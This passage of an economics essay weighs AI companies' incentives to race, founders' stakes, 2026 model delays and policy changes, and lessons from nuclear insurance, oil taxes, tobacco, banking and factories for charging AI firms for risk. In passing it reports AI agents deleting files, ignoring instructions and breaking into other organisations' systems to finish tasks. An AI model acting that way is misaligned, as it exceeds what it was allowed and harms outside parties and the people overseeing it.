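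About 94 per cent of the benefit from extra device capacity comes from changes in prices, and hardly any comes from lower risk. The two-industry case is therefore weak evidence that companies take too little risk. It resembles the example with $150 billion for users, in which a company does not count a benefit to others. The exception also disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices.

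Pinter had no data on how much capacity agents divert, so he asked four AI models for plausible figures. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, but two of the 36 scenarios put that chance at about 68 and 83 per cent. These figures are guesses, and they come from models made by the companies whose risks are in question.

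Owners do not necessarily spend too little on safety checks of their AI agents, because when everyone checks more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. But moving a little money from extra AI capacity into checks makes people better off if common risk falls when agents divert less.

### Founders with their own lives at stake

An AI founder would die in an extinction like everybody else, which seems a strong reason for care. Suppose a founder owns 2 per cent of the $1 trillion company, a stake worth $20 billion. Moving faster raises the value of the stake by $200 million, but it also adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes the stake out, an expected loss of $20 million. If the disaster would also kill everyone, the net gain of $180 million is worth the risk only to a founder who values staying alive at less than $180 billion. Most people would accept a 0.1 per cent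 chance of death for far less than $180 million, but another $200 million hardly changes the life of someone who already has $20 billion. A founder who cared only about personal comfort might well refuse.

That founder may still go ahead if rivals will build the same system anyway. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion. If only one races, it takes the whole market, and if both race or both wait, they split it. Each company that races adds a separate chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what one company can expect.

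| What happens | Each racer adds a 10% risk | Each racer adds a 60% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| This company races alone | $900 billion | $400 billion |
| Both race | $405 billion | $80 billion |
| Only the rival races | Nothing | Nothing |

At a 10 per cent risk, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up with less than if they had both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, a company does best by waiting if it trusts its rival to wait, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. This change happens at a 50 per cent risk if the companies count only money, and at a lower risk if their leaders also count their own lives.

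*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual argument that each side has to build AI because the other will. The objection is strong for anyone who thinks the danger is very high, and who therefore needs a way to check what rivals are doing more than a fine for going ahead. But the usual argument still holds for companies that put the risk at a few per cent, and the risk to their leaders' own lives makes little difference to it.

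### Reputation and customers

Consumers switch easily between AI services, so companies lose business when customers notice failures, such as an agent deleting files or ignoring instructions. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to check an AI's work and vouch for it to become one of a company's strongest advantages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, and lists the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome.

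OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model fits this view. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Business customers and the public want the same thing here, since neither wants an agent that breaks into other people's systems to finish its job.

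Customers have little reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on everyone. Someone who buys a safer chatbot pays the whole extra price but removes almost none of the danger to the world or to themselves. This may be why so many people use AI while thinking that it is moving too fast. The LessWrong post cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Catalini and colleagues also expect businesses to use agents that nobody has checked whenever checking costs too much, keeping the gain and leaving the risk with everyone else.

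Reputation also depends on what outsiders find out. In May 2026 Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fear of bad publicity can make a company more careful but also less willing to disclose incidents.

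### How competition affected safety decisions in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without rivals, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race between volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

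The researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, although they had predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely. A person's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind.

If companies behave like this, making them pay for more of the damage might slow them less than economists expect. But the researchers looked for the effects of falling behind only after their planned tests had failed, and the players risked only their own winnings and couldn't hurt outsiders. An executive with lawyers, a board and years to decide may also respond differently from a volunteer in a short game.

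Anthropic's change of safety policy in February 2026 is the best-documented real case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original 2023 policy, in which the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to carry out the measures it recommends for the industry on its own.

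Anthropic gives competition as a reason for weakening its commitment to pause AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which one developer pauses, others continue, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

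OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI must check that the danger has changed and say so publicly.

These are strong signs that competition has weakened promises, but weaker evidence that it has changed conduct. Anthropic writes in the same policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and no published record shows that it left out a safeguard on a particular model to keep up with a rival. Anthropic (2026), the announcement of the change, also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. The company's tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a RAND report had called the strictest security standard "currently not possible". *Responsible Scaling Policy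 v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But a company that wants to grow would rather blame its rivals than its own ambition, so outsiders should treat these explanations with some caution.

Rivalry has also spread safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done the same. In May 2025, when competition was already intense, Anthropic switched on stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says the cost to its business was reasonable. Companies seem willing to copy and keep measures that cost them little, but Anthropic gave up the promise that could have stopped its development while rivals continued.

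Anthropic still makes a conditional version of that promise. It commits to following its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company in the 60 per cent case would act this way, because it wants to wait only if its rival does. The promise also doesn't require Anthropic to do anything until the others agree.

The pauses of 2026 are the main evidence that companies are not simply racing, since a company that cared only about staying ahead would not have delayed its own models. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In January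 of that year, Dario Amodei had argued in an essay that the prize was too attractive to trust anyone in the race to slow it down, according to Quartz.

The companies also faced pressures other than competition. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). By the autumn, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet the president. The delays could therefore reflect fear of regulation or bad publicity as much as concern about catastrophe.

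The pauses were also short. The gap between Gan's racing companies and his common rule is 51 months, while Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An agreement among American companies would not remove that reason to hurry.

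## Do earlier industries show how to divide gains and dangers, and where does the comparison fail?

Nuclear power, oil, tobacco, banking and the early factories also enriched their owners while exposing other people to danger. In each case governments eventually moved part of the cost back to the industry, through compulsory insurance, a tax on every barrel of oil, lawsuits, fees on banks or laws on working conditions. They usually did so after a disaster or decades of harm.

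### Nuclear power: insurance shared between operators

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts. Insurers had no past accidents to estimate the risk from. Private cover stopped at $50 million to $65 million, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy this cover, promised federal money for damage above it and capped the total. Congress later replaced the federal money with payments from the operators.

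The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, sets out the present layers in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*:

- The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion.
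- If the money still looks too little, each owner can owe another 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
- Above that the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

The total cover is a little over $16 billion. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million, half of the private cover then available. American operators have never had to make the shared payments.

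A nuclear plant's owners and customers gain from it, while the people who live nearby bear most of the danger. Operators share the payments for an accident, so a company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for one at somebody else's plant. This gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. When one utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the regulator, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

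Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public carries the risk above it for free. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $116 billion of damage. The industry would pay $16 billion, so the public's expected loss on the other $100 billion is $1 million a year, almost as much as the insurance premium. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is ten times as large. The world's reactors have had two accidents of roughly this size, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years, which matches the higher rate, though well-regulated reactors are probably safer than the average.

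Removing the liability cap would not by itself make the industry pay. Japan sets no limit on an operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident of 2011 the government had to finance and take control of the plant's owner. In 2016 the government estimated the cost of compensation and decontamination at about ¥13.5 trillion (nearly $120 billion), about seven times the American pool.

Trout uses a similar argument to defend a liability cap for AI. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so victims do better if the law sets the cap well above what it owns and makes the company insure the whole amount. Trout also argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

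The $200 billion cap no longer meets Trout's condition. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in March 2025, so a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance would have increased what its victims could recover. At the offer price, Anthropic's issued shares are worth $1.1 trillion. If a disaster wiped out three quarters of that value, the company would still be worth more than $200 billion, and the cap would protect its shareholders.

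*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI because both could do sudden damage on a scale that ordinary compensation cannot handle, though it says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Tran is more doubtful about copying the government's part in the scheme, since private companies develop AI for profit and its benefits are less clearly a public good than those of vaccination or energy.

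Congress also had more leverage over utilities than it has over AI companies. Utilities would not build without protection, so Congress could demand insurance in return. Anthropic raised a record sum even though it has warned investors that it may be unable to insure some of its risks. A government that wanted an AI company to join a shared scheme would have to compel it or offer something else it needs, such as permission to build data centres.

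### Oil and toxic waste: taxes that lapse

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The next year Congress made the companies responsible for a spill liable, up to certain limits, for the cleanup and for other people's losses. It also began taxing each barrel of oil to finance a fund that the government can use immediately after a spill. The government then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Oil companies and motorists gain from the oil, while coastal towns, fishing crews and workers on rigs and ships face the danger.

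The oil spill tax has lapsed three times. *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, records that the tax began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990, expired at the end of 1994 and returned in 2006. It expired again at the end of 2018 and returned in 2020 at 9 cents. It last expired on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser still described it as expired in June 2026.

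The tax raised about $500 million a year while it was in force, according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018). At 9 cents, it is about an eighth of 1 per cent of the price of a $70 barrel, and careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones. A tax like this can build up a fund, but it gives companies no reason to prevent spills.

There is a reasonable case for letting the tax lapse, because the fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than the government spent from it. But the fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP and other responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, 45 times that limit.

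BP paid far more than the liability limit required. The law then made a company pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill from its offshore rig, but capped compensation for other people's losses at $75 million. BP promised under heavy political pressure not to rely on the cap, and a judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. BP sold tens of billions of dollars of assets to pay. A small driller would have gone bankrupt. The cap is still only about $168 million.

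AI companies differ in size in the same way. Alphabet could pay for a $67 billion accident, but a start-up that releases an open-weight model could not, although its model might do as much damage. The oil tax is also charged per barrel, and more barrels mean more oil to spill. AI has no comparable unit, because a million chatbot answers about recipes carry less danger than one answer about a virus.

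Even the tax on oil leaves some oil out. In 2011 the tax authority decided that oil made from oil sands was not "crude oil", so companies pay no tax on it, although the fund pays to clean it up.

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to deal with toxic waste sites. It can force companies to clean up sites they polluted, even if the dumping was legal at the time. Taxes on oil and chemicals helped pay for orphaned sites, whose polluters had disappeared or could not afford the work. Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. By 2003 the money collected from industry had run out, and ordinary taxpayers covered most of the cost of the orphaned sites.

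The tax on chemicals returned in July 2022 and the one on oil in January 2023, after more than 26 years in which neither industry had paid them. The oil rate is 18 cents a barrel in 2026, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). This time Congress set no end date for the oil tax, as KPMG (2026) notes, so it will continue unless Congress repeals it. The separate oil spill tax lapses unless Congress votes to renew it every few years, which favors its opponents.

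### Tobacco: decades of harm before payment

By 1950 studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies made their first large payments to the states almost 50 years later. In the meantime the companies' shareholders profited, while smokers, their families and public health programmes bore the harm and expense.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how the companies drowned out independent research at critical moments. Weaker federal rules also overrode the states' attempts to act.

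Smokers sued tobacco companies for decades and almost always lost, partly because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s US states sued instead, to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and to continue paying afterwards. The companies also accepted limits on advertising. The other four states had already reached their own settlements.

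The $206 billion comes to about $8 billion a year. The CDC, the US public health agency, estimates that health care for smoking-related illness cost more than $240 billion in 2018, so the payments cover about 3 per cent of that. The agency also attributes more than 480,000 deaths a year to smoking.

Smokers probably paid for most of the settlement. On the day it was reached, the largest tobacco companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans were buying about 23 billion packs a year, so the increase would bring in around $10 billion a year if sales held up, more than the average yearly payment. The higher price discouraged smoking, but it took money from the people the industry had harmed.

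The states also gained a financial interest in continued smoking, because the payments shrink when companies sell fewer cigarettes. Several borrowed against future payments, and most spent little of the money helping people quit.

Bommasani and colleagues defend comparing AI companies to tobacco companies on one point, that both know more about the risks of their products than anyone else does. They say that AI companies need not have the same motives, and point out that many have published safety frameworks and supported transparency. AI executives talk openly about disaster, which tobacco executives did not, but they can still keep particular incidents quiet, as Google did with Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked.

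The states' lawsuits also suggest a way around proving that AI caused a particular harm. If AI raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals from 100 to 150, no single hospital can win its case, but a government that pays for all the hospitals could claim for the extra 50 attacks. However, it would have to know that there would have been 100 attacks without AI. Researchers could work out the equivalent figure for smoking only because millions of people did not smoke and doctors had recorded causes of death for decades.

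### Banks: fees, rescues and the value of an expected rescue

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if all its customers want their money at once. Since 1934 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has promised to repay American depositors, today up to $250,000 for each customer at each bank. Banks fund this promise through fees, which are higher for riskier banks. The fund held about $137 billion at the end of 2024, or 1.28 per cent of the deposits it insures.

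The FDIC's deposit insurance fund does not have to be large enough for every crisis, because the surviving banks can refill it. Almost 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013 cost the fund about $70 billion, and by the end of 2009 it had a deficit of nearly $21 billion. The FDIC made the remaining banks pay three years' fees in advance. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected even deposits above the insurance limit, and the FDIC charged other banks, mostly large ones, about $16 billion to cover the cost.

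Deposit insurance could not deal with the largest banks and insurers in 2008, whose failure might have brought down others. The US Treasury put $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. Taxpayers made money, but only because the gamble succeeded. Unemployment still rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and people who had never worked in finance lost jobs and homes. Bank executives and traders kept most of what they had earned in the years before the crisis.

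An expected rescue works like the formal guarantee that OpenAI's finance chief mentioned, because lenders charge less interest to a bank they believe the government will save. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this belief was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. The US Government Accountability Office found the same year that the American banks' advantage had shrunk or reversed since the financial crisis, perhaps because new laws made rescues less likely.

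Anthropic has had little of this benefit, because it relies on shareholders more than lenders. Data centre owners would gain more from an expected rescue.

The case for rescuing a failing AI company is also weaker than the case for rescuing a bank. Tran argues that delay in an AI incident may do less damage than delay in a financial crisis. Telecoms companies offer a closer comparison. Their investment in the United States rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 and fell back to $49 billion in 2002, according to a study that Marciniak cites. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt without a rescue, and the fibre networks built in the boom later supported the internet's growth. AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre, so a failed AI company would leave less behind.

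Bank regulators have also learned how to close a company while keeping its service running. The FDIC typically takes over a failed bank on a Friday and reopens it under a new owner on Monday. Customers keep their accounts, but shareholders lose their money. Large banks must write plans for their own failure, and a government could require the same of an AI company that hospitals or the armed forces depend on. But a buyer of a bank knows what its loans are worth, whereas a buyer of a frontier model would take on risks that nobody has measured.

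### The early British factories

The factory comparison concerns wages more than accidents. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The pause is the earlier period, named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

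Profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late 18th century to more than 40 per cent in the middle of the 19th. Allen explains the pause in wage growth with a model in which only property owners save. In his account, new inventions made machines more profitable, but the country had too few of them, so their owners earned high returns. They invested part of their profits in more machines, and by about the middle of the century there were enough for wages to rise along with output, though many workers had died by then.

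Other economic historians dispute almost every number. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) recalculates output per worker and compares several wage estimates.

| Measure | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker, as Allen reports it | 46% |
| Output per worker, with newer data | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's estimate, which Allen quotes | 12% |
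| Real wages, with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf's estimate | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark's estimate | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, there was no pause. Allen replies that neither Clark's wage figures nor his output figures improve on the older ones, and Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage estimates. Even with Allen's own wage index, though, Crafts finds that workers' share of national income rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, while Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. Profits still gained, but at the expense of landowners' rents.

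The two results differ because Crafts measures wages in two ways. Suppose a weaver earns £30 a year for making cloth worth £50. A machine then doubles the amount of cloth and competition halves its price, so the cloth is still worth £50 and the weaver still earns £30, or 60 per cent of the income. That wage now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread or housing, so a family that spends most of its money on food is hardly better off. Something similar could happen if AI made software and entertainment much cheaper while rents stayed high.

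Crafts concludes that the British Industrial Revolution is a poor guide to AI because output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year until 1830. Fast population growth also held wages down, and even a small rise was good by pre-industrial standards. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) also attributes the pause in wage growth to bad harvests and debts from the Napoleonic Wars. It accuses people who cite the pause of wanting to slow AI, but their motives have no bearing on the wage data. Allen's model reproduces the pause without wars or harvests, which weakens the case that they caused it but doesn't rule it out.

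The disagreement is over averages, but the losses of handloom weavers, who worked at home, are beyond dispute. Their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Their trade had boomed after machines cut the work of spinning 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours in the early 18th century to 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn created well-paid work for weavers, including many former spinners, until power looms automated weaving too. Workers who move from writing software to checking what AI writes could likewise do well until that work is automated.

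Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to defend the comparison with AI. They argue that automation raises wages only if it creates new tasks or enough hiring elsewhere, and only if workers have the power to claim part of the gain. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) repeats the argument for today's policymakers. In Allen's account, enough investment raises wages without any change in workers' power. Both explanations fit the timing, because investment, new kinds of work and political reform all increased in the same decades.

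Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and until 1824 the law banned workers from bargaining together. In 1819 troops in Manchester attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people demanding political reform. An 1833 law limited children's hours in textile mills and sent four inspectors to enforce it across the country. It took until 1897 for a law to make employers pay for most industrial injuries even when they had not been careless.

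Today's workers can vote and join unions, so they could claim a part of AI's gains sooner. But the clearest losers so far are young people whom companies did not hire, and a person without a job has no employer to bargain with. AI may also raise output much faster than steam did. According to the IMF's magazine (2025), the gains from computers and the internet already came far faster than the early gains from steam. Faster growth would leave more to share but give displaced workers less time to adjust.

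### What AI lacks

Where insurance, taxes and fees worked in these industries, they did so because of features that frontier AI only partly shares. The table leaves out the factories, where the remedy was mainly labour law.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Oil spills | Tobacco | Banks | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record of past accidents | None in 1957, long now | Long | Decades of death records | Long | A few years of small incidents |
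| Harm that people can measure and trace | Mostly | Yes | Across a population, rarely for one person | Yes | Sometimes |
| Activity in one country | Plants yes, fallout no | Mostly | No, but each country can sue | Partly | Rarely |
| Losses a fund could cover | Up to $16 billion | Up to $1.5 billion a spill | No fund | Most failures | Small and medium ones |
| Time to learn from small accidents | Decades | Decades | Wasted | Decades | Months between models |

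A missing accident record is the smallest of these obstacles. Nuclear insurers began without one, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they have since done well at pricing the risk they bear, though their policy limits protect them from catastrophic losses. They did this by inspecting each plant and studying how it could fail. Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. It will be harder for them, because engineers can list the pumps and valves in a reactor and test each one, while nobody can yet list the ways a large AI model might misbehave. A reactor also runs for decades with much the same design, so last year's inspection still helps insurers judge this year's risk.

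Tracing harm is a larger problem because many companies can stand between a developer and a victim. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator alone liable, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Germany and Austria objected when European governments drafted similar rules, partly because a careless supplier would escape liability. Tran finds no easy answer to who the operator's equivalent would be in AI. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and the chatbot gives patients false advice, the company is easy to identify but may have no money, and the American developer may never have heard of it. Trout would make the developer liable because it is usually better able to prevent a disaster and to pay for it. That works less well for a model that anybody can download and alter.

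Fallout from a nuclear reactor can cross borders, even though the reactor stays in the country that licenses it. In Western Europe, the Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of operators' insurance, €500 million from the government and €300 million from the member states together. Eastern Europe's plants came under a separate treaty, the Vienna Convention, which had no link to the Paris Convention until the late 1980s. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. Governments have had 60 years to agree on who pays for accidents at a few hundred large, visible buildings, yet some countries with reactors, including China, remain outside both treaties. An agreement covering every AI service used across a border would be harder to reach.

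The size of the fund matters most for catastrophic risk. Suppose the six companies that promised the White House outside audits copied the nuclear scheme. A $16 billion pool would cost each about $2.7 billion, which all of them could pay. At Trout's $200 billion, each would owe $33 billion, or about ten months of OpenAI's revenue. A $5 trillion disaster would cost each more than $800 billion, which they could not pay. The accident might also ruin the companies meant to share the bill. After Fukushima, Japan shut all its reactors within 14 months, and a government might likewise suspend every frontier model after an AI disaster.

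Sharing payments could still be worthwhile for accidents that the pool can cover. With only six members, each would owe a large share of any bill and so would have a strong reason to watch the others. But American utilities rarely competed for the same customers when they set up their inspection institute, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. AI companies would be revealing their secrets to competitors.

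Learning from accidents takes time and somebody with the power to act. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first large computer worm, released by a student in 1988, which infected 5 to 10 per cent of the machines on the internet within a day. It was a relatively harmless warning about weaknesses that researchers already knew. The courts punished the student, but nobody had the authority to redesign the network, and commercial users later inherited its flaws. AI companies have responded to their small accidents by pausing some training and restricting internet access. These steps were voluntary, and the next model usually arrives before outsiders have finished investigating the last one.

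### Where the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is software with thousands of uses, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. But an imperfect comparison can still help, for example by showing which policies would fail. After 1945 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to lock in America's lead. American companies that propose worldwide limits on AI while they are ahead can expect the same suspicion.

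Independent checks are useful for AI even though its accidents differ from those of other industries. Bommasani and colleagues cite energy companies as well as tobacco companies, because energy companies' own simulations predicted damage from climate change and outsiders could not examine those simulations at the time. The researchers advise trusting the AI industry's expertise but verifying its claims through third parties. A government can require this verification now, without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

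The closest parallel is with governments that both promote and regulate an industry. Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then split the agency because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The office that regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion also collected the government's oil royalties, and the federal government broke it up within weeks of the disaster. American states that rely partly on payments from tobacco companies face a milder form of the same conflict.

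With nuclear power and offshore oil, the US government separated promoting the industry from regulating its safety only after safety had visibly suffered. The US body that tests frontier models sits in a department whose main purpose is to help American business, and the administration has stopped it from publishing its results. Britain's institute has tested more productively, although its ministry is also responsible for attracting AI investment.

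## Could taxes, fees or levies make AI companies pay for the risks?

In most older industries, companies began paying for the danger only after people had been hurt. A government could charge AI companies earlier. Supporters of early charges often want quite different ones, because they disagree about who owes the money and what it is for.

### Who should pay for safety

If the United States decided to spend $10 billion a year on making AI safer, the most familiar rule for raising the money would be that whoever causes a danger pays for it, as polluters do. Developers that added more risk would pay more. But nobody can measure how much risk each developer adds, so the government would have to base each company's share on something it can count, such as computing power. A careful company with many chips would then pay more than a careless company with few.

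Others would charge whoever benefits. Founders and shareholders would pay a lot, but so would the public, because users normally get much of the benefit of a new technology. If the 115 million American users aged 18 to 64 split the whole bill, each would owe $87 a year, well over half of the typical user's gain. Under this approach, a reckless developer with no profits and few customers would owe almost nothing.

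Rich people and companies could most easily pay for AI's risks. Ability to pay is a good reason to tax wealth in general, but it applies just as well to people who made their money from oil or property. A tax based on ability to pay also gives AI developers no reason to be careful.

The remaining option is to fund safety through ordinary taxes, as countries fund their armies. Safety is a public good that protects people whether or not they paid for it, so private buyers will pay for too little of it. An equal split would cost each American about $29 a year. But taxpayers would then be paying to reduce a danger that companies create for profit. AI products would stay too cheap, and companies would sell more of them than if they paid for the risks themselves.

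A government can cover different costs in different ways. Charging whoever causes the danger makes most sense where the charge could change a developer's behavior. General taxation suits basic research that helps every country.

### Changing behaviour, raising revenue and funding oversight

Faivre and Cen separate three purposes of an AI tax: discouraging harmful activity, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. A single tax rarely serves all three well. A tax that discourages an activity raises less money the better it works, while a tax meant to support displaced workers should fall on something companies will keep doing. An oversight fee has to bring in a steady sum, because a regulator must pay its staff even in a year when developers pause training.

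Oversight is also by far the cheapest of the three. A regulator with a budget of $100 million a year would cost less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue at their third-quarter rate, or about 2 cents on a $20 subscription.

Faivre and Cen then look for a charge to suit each kind of harm.

| Harm | Charge they consider | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dearer electricity and water near data centres | A tax per kilowatt-hour or gallon, paid by the operator | It also falls on computing that has nothing to do with AI |
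| Payroll tax lost when AI replaces workers | A tax on AI profits above a threshold, or on companies' purchases of AI services | Profits do not show who lost a job, and companies can avoid a tax on purchases by running their own models |
| Lost income for writers and artists | A tax on generative AI profits, with relief for companies that pay creators | Companies may make a few large deals and ignore most creators |
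| Market power of a few developers | A tax on economic rent | Rent is hard to identify |
| Catastrophic and biological risks from large models | A tax on unusually high profits | It takes the same from careful and careless companies |
| Loss of privacy, discrimination | None | A price would suggest that a company may buy the right to do it |

Taxes, fees and levies are least suited to catastrophic risk. A tax on unusually high profits would collect money from the companies that gain most from large models, but a developer could not lower its bill by being more careful. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax based on a model's size would encourage companies to build models just under the threshold. They also discuss lower taxes for systems that do well in safety tests, which would stop rewarding care if companies learned to pass the tests without making their systems safer.

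### Why a corrective tax is hard to set

A corrective tax equals the external cost of an activity. In the earlier example, a company could earn $10 billion by releasing a model sooner, but this would add a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 trillion disaster, and other people would bear $99 billion of the expected loss. A $99 billion tax on the early release would make the company wait. That is the right result if users would have gained $40 billion from the early release, but if they would have gained $150 billion, the tax would block a release that society should want. The government would therefore have to subtract the users' gain from the external cost when setting the tax.

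The charge also depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator put the chance of disaster at 0.005 per cent, the charge would be about $5 billion and the company would go ahead.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a further problem: developers may honestly believe the risk is lower than the regulator does. Suppose a developer could sell a model to a million people for $100 each. The regulator sees a one in five chance that the model will do $1 billion of damage to other people, and the developer sees a one in a hundred chance. If the government bills the developer only after damage happens, the developer expects to pay $10 million and releases the model. The regulator expects $200 million of damage, twice the $100 million in sales. Liability law has the same weakness, even when the company is rich enough to pay, because a developer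 that thinks damage is unlikely does not expect to be billed.

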